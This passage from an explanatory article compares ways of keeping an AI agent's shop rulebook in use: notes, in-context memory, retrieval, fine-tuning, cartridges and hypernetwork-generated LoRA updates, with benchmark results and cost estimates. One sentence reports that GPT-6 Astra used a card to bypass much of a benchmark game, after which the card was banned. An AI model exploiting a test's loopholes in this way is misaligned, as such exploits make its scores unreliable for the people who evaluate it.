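To find out when the methods work, the researchers had a model describe the cause of each failure and turned the descriptions into embeddings. From these they calculated a Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct causes a sample contains. Gains tended to be smaller when the failures were more varied, with a correlation of −0.5. The methods did best on a task that always asks which name stands between two others in a list. Variety depended mostly on the dataset, and there were only five datasets, so some other difference between them could partly explain the link. However, the link remained in an analysis that controlled for other factors.

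Larger models in the Qwen3 family, up to 235 billion weights, didn't benefit more consistently than smaller ones, but the comparison included none of the leading closed models. For the shop, learned notes look most promising for a mistake that keeps recurring in the same form, such as refunds to the wrong card, but they probably won't help much with a hundred unrelated mistakes.

### Learning on the job

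A simpler form of memory is to leave earlier tasks in the prompt. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* compares this with several memory systems on six series of related tasks, such as fixing bugs in one program or playing poker against an opponent with exploitable habits. The gain is a system's score minus its score when it starts every task afresh. These are the averages for GPT-5.4 in mid-2026:

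| Memory | Score | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain in-context learning | 0.189 | 0.189 | $18.39 |
| Mem0 (stores facts and retrieves them) | 0.148 | 0.224 | $18.34 |
| Notepad | 0.104 | 0.156 | $14.28 |
| ACE | 0.066 | 0.077 | $62.75 |

Plain in-context learning with Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had the highest overall score, 0.196. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained more than the plain prompt, apparently because it started from a lower score without memory. A full history loses nothing, which is a large advantage while it fits in the context window. But the longest series has only 120 tasks, and a busy shop could get more requests than that in an hour.

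Newer models are better at learning from notes. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, agents play an obscure card game ten times and keep notes between games. An agent's score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it reaches in the better of its last two games. To measure learning, Epoch AI subtracts the score of agents that play only two games from this score. In July 2026, the difference was around zero or negative. By October, the extra practice helped Claude Opus 5.5 reach five more objectives in one setting and other leading models reach two to three more.

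The benchmark can't show how much of this comes from the notes, because compaction summaries also carry information forward. In July, outside auditors found that agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategies and left contradictions in them. Epoch AI has since seen more capable models write better notes. It also had to ban one card after GPT-6 Astra used it to bypass much of the game, a trick the best human player had also found.

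Notes survive compaction if the software stores them in a file, so they help in long tasks. But when the model reads them back, prompt length, position and distractors affect how well it uses them, just as with any other text in the prompt.

### What retrieval fixes and what it adds

Retrieval keeps the prompt short, and an update takes effect as soon as the shop replaces the stored passage. But the search can miss a passage or return a misleading one. If a refund decision needs three rules and the search has an independent 95% chance of finding each, it finds all three only 86% of the time (0.95³ ≈ 0.86). The prompt would then lack at least one needed rule in about one decision in seven.

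Retrieval is most likely to miss rules that the customer's question doesn't suggest, like most of the rules about form and procedure in CL-bench, where retrieval hardly helped. It also splits documents into passages, so it may return a rule without the exception that follows it. With perfect search, short prompts do much better than long ones, as in Chroma's test on chat histories.

Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, used five collections, including patient records and financial reports, to test a method that combines search with compressed documents. When the right document was chosen for it, the method scored a few points lower than the full text on most collections. With real search, it matched or beat ordinary retrieval of text passages, which suggests that ordinary retrieval also loses some accuracy against a full document. However, this comparison favors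 the full document because the researchers had already picked the right one.

A learned prompt can sometimes replace retrieval. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write code for an unfamiliar AMD chip. Its programs used 4.3% of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average, 16.3% with retrieval from technical manuals, and 26.9% with a single prompt written by GEPA and no retrieval. GEPA generated that prompt using the manuals and optimized it on the same tasks, so the result doesn't show how well the prompt would work on new ones.

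### Fine-tuning and the reversed question

Once a rule is in the weights, a model can't lose it when the context is summarized or miss it because of where it appears in the prompt. But the model may be able to use the rule only in the form in which it learned it.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. One dataset introduces invented celebrities by name and then describes them, for example Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time". The test reverses the order, giving the description and asking the model to pick the right name from four. The model was almost always right when the facts were in its prompt, but its accuracy was close to zero after fine-tuning.

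That is worse than guessing, which would give 25%. The training data also included other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always favored those names. This pushed the score below chance, but the model clearly hadn't learned to get from this description to this name. A likely reason is that training makes the description more probable after the name, without having to make the name more probable after the description. When the name and description are both in the prompt, attention can match them in either direction.

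In-context learning was also much better than fine-tuning at combining two facts, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", to conclude that all troff are yomp. Its lead was smaller on a large set of linked facts about 110 categories with invented names, where a fine-tuned model could sometimes work out a reversed fact from other facts in the set. Both methods struggled with categories that had only one fact in the training texts.

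The remedy is to draw the inferences before training and add them to the training data. A model rephrases and reverses each sentence, then reads the documents together and writes out what follows from them. For example, it might derive "before refunding a credit card, check that the customer didn't pay by gift card" from "gift-card purchases can't be refunded to a credit card". Fine-tuning on the enlarged data did about as well as in-context learning on the questions about celebrities, and often better on the linked facts.

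Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model. The nonsense words in most of their datasets may have held back in-context learning, and on the largest datasets the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents. Still, the advantage they found for prompting fits the results on labelled examples, where prompting usually did at least as well as fine-tuning on the same amount of data.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) trains a model to prepare such data itself. The system, SEAL, has the model write out implications of a passage, fine-tunes a copy on them, and rewards the model when the copy answers questions better. Accuracy on questions about a passage no longer in the prompt rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, which would still be far too low for refunds. *STABLE* (2025) points out that SEAL's successive updates can overwrite what the model learned before, and adds a check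 that each update must pass before it is applied. A shop that retrains its model every month would need a similar check.

### Compressing a document into a cache

Context distillation trains on the model's own answers about a document. The teacher is the model with the document in its prompt, and the student is the same model without it. Training brings the student's probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

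$$D = \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Here p(y) is the teacher's probability for token y and q(y) is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives "gift card" 90% and "Mastercard" 10%, counting each as one token, while the student gives both 50%. The divergence is 0.37. It falls to 0.04 when the student gives 80% and 20%, and to zero when the two agree.

*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to train a cache, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The cache, called a cartridge, is a small set of keys and values that replaces those of the whole document. Training adjusts it until the model answers as if the document were in its prompt. For the training data, the model writes and answers its own questions about one chunk of text at a time. When the researchers trained a cartridge only to reproduce the document, the model could recite the text but answered other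 questions badly.

Cartridges trained by self-quizzing matched ordinary prompting while using 38.6 times less memory, and a server could produce 26.4 times as much text per second. Training one for an 8-billion-weight Llama took about half an hour on a machine with eight H100 processors. The 484,000-token Kalamang textbook is far too long for that model's context window, but a cartridge trained on all of it did as well as a prompt containing a 60,000-token version shortened by hand.

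Cartridges also did little harm to other abilities. Enlarging a cartridge from 0.15 to 0.96 gigabytes lowered accuracy on unrelated exam questions only from 54.7% to 54.3%. When the researchers stored a document in a LoRA update instead, enlarging the update from 0.15 to 1.06 gigabytes lowered accuracy from 54.7% to 45.3%.

#### Updating one document among many

A single cartridge for a whole rulebook needs retraining whenever a page changes. Hardalov and colleagues therefore gave each document its own cartridge, but cartridges trained separately interfered with one another. On questions about 20 patients, Qwen3 8B scored 73.6% with only the right patient's cartridge loaded and 26.0% with all 20, which was worse than the 37.5% it scored with no record at all. Training the cartridges together raised the score with all 20 loaded to 77.8%, and changing the order of the documents' cartridges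 made no difference.

Compression is costly where exact figures matter:

| Document | Patient records | Stories and articles | Financial reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text in the prompt | 87.4% | 82.5% | 66.8% |
| Compressed 2 times | 81.1% | 78.6% | 62.7% |
| Compressed 20 times | 78.9% | 77.6% | 45.0% |
| Compressed 100 times | 77.3% | 76.4% | 23.0% |
| None | 37.5% | 43.6% | 2.9% |

According to the paper's summary, the model loses 2 to 6 points even at high compression. Losses on the stories and articles were roughly in that range, but on the financial reports the model lost almost 22 points at a compression of 20. A returns policy full of deadlines and dollar limits is probably more like the financial reports.

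### Weight updates in under a second

Half an hour of training is too slow for documents that change by the hour. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, train a second network, called a hypernetwork, to read a document and produce a LoRA update directly. The update to a weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \alpha BA$$

The factor α sets the strength of the update. If W has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it contains 4 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so together they contain 32,000 numbers.

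For Gemma 2 2B, the hypernetwork took less than a second, while distillation with generated questions took more than 100 seconds. On short passages, the updated model reached 82.5% of the score it got with the text in its prompt. On longer documents, it reached about 85% of that score on one set of questions and about half on two others.

The updates also made the model worse at answering unrelated questions. With the sentence "You are a useful assistant" in its prompt, the model scored 0.201 on ordinary factual questions. When Charakorn and colleagues made an update from that sentence instead, it scored 0.096. The hypernetwork had trained only on questions about the document at hand, so its updates may push the model to treat every question as if it were about a document. Adding unrelated questions to the training might fix this, but the researchers didn't test it.

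*Encode Once, Answer Many* (October 2026) outperforms earlier hypernetworks and also works in conversations of several turns, but it still performs worse than a model with the document in its prompt. *Internalizer* (October 2026) applies the idea to DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. On unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the updated model predicted the next token correctly 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more than without the update. This measures recitation, which was a poor guide to question answering in the Cartridges experiments. Internalizer's developers have not yet tested it on real tasks.

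The least tested property of all these methods is how long their effects last. Compaction can't erase a weight update or a cartridge, but in the main Cartridges experiments the model answered one question at a time, so the results can't show whether it would still follow a stored refund rule after hundreds of steps.

### A rulebook that changes every month

Suppose the shop's rulebook has 15,000 tokens, about the median length in *HANDBOOK.md*, and the model uses it 5,000 times a day, or 150,000 times a month. The invented prices used earlier are $1 per million prompt tokens, $0.10 per million cached tokens, and $48 a day for a server for a customised model.

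| Method | Prompt tokens for rules, per request | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rulebook, not cached | 15,000 | $2,250 |
| Whole rulebook, cached | 15,000 | $225 |
| Retrieval of three 500-token passages | 1,500 | $225 |
| Fine-tuned model on its own server | 0 | $1,440 plus training |
| Cartridge on its own server | 0 (750 cached positions) | $1,440 plus training |

If cached tokens are discounted by 90%, sending the whole rulebook from the cache costs the same as retrieving a tenth of it at full price. That discount is realistic. When Zhang and colleagues measured ACE's long prompts with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of the input tokens came from the cache, which cut the input cost by 82.6%.

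Small differences in accuracy matter more than these costs. If the error rate rises by one percentage point, the shop makes 50 more wrong decisions a day, or 1,500 a month. Switching to a free method with that higher error rate would save only $225 a month, or 15 cents for each additional mistake.

The shop should therefore keep the entire rulebook in the system prompt, where compaction won't remove it, and replace the whole text each month. Appending amendments would leave old rules in the prompt that contradict the new ones. If older purchases fall under the previous rules, ordinary code can choose the right version from the purchase date.

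Retrieval still makes sense for order records and similar past cases, which are too many to fit in the prompt. A short list of learned notes could cover recurring mistakes, with each note linked to a rule so that staff can remove it when the rule changes. Exact values such as the customer's balance should come from code.

Before each switch, the shop should run the new version on several hundred past cases with known answers. These should include cases that approach a rule from the opposite direction, cases with the sections shuffled, and cases with the request late in a long session. With 500 cases and an accuracy of about 95%, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 500), or about one percentage point, so the test would probably detect a three-point drop but not a half-point drop.

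If the rulebook were a million tokens long, it would barely fit in the largest context windows and would cost $15,000 a month even with caching. The shop would do better to retrieve complete sections instead, with their exceptions. Cartridges could save enough at that size to cover the cost of their server, provided the rules depend little on exact figures and the shop can retrain and test the changed sections every month.
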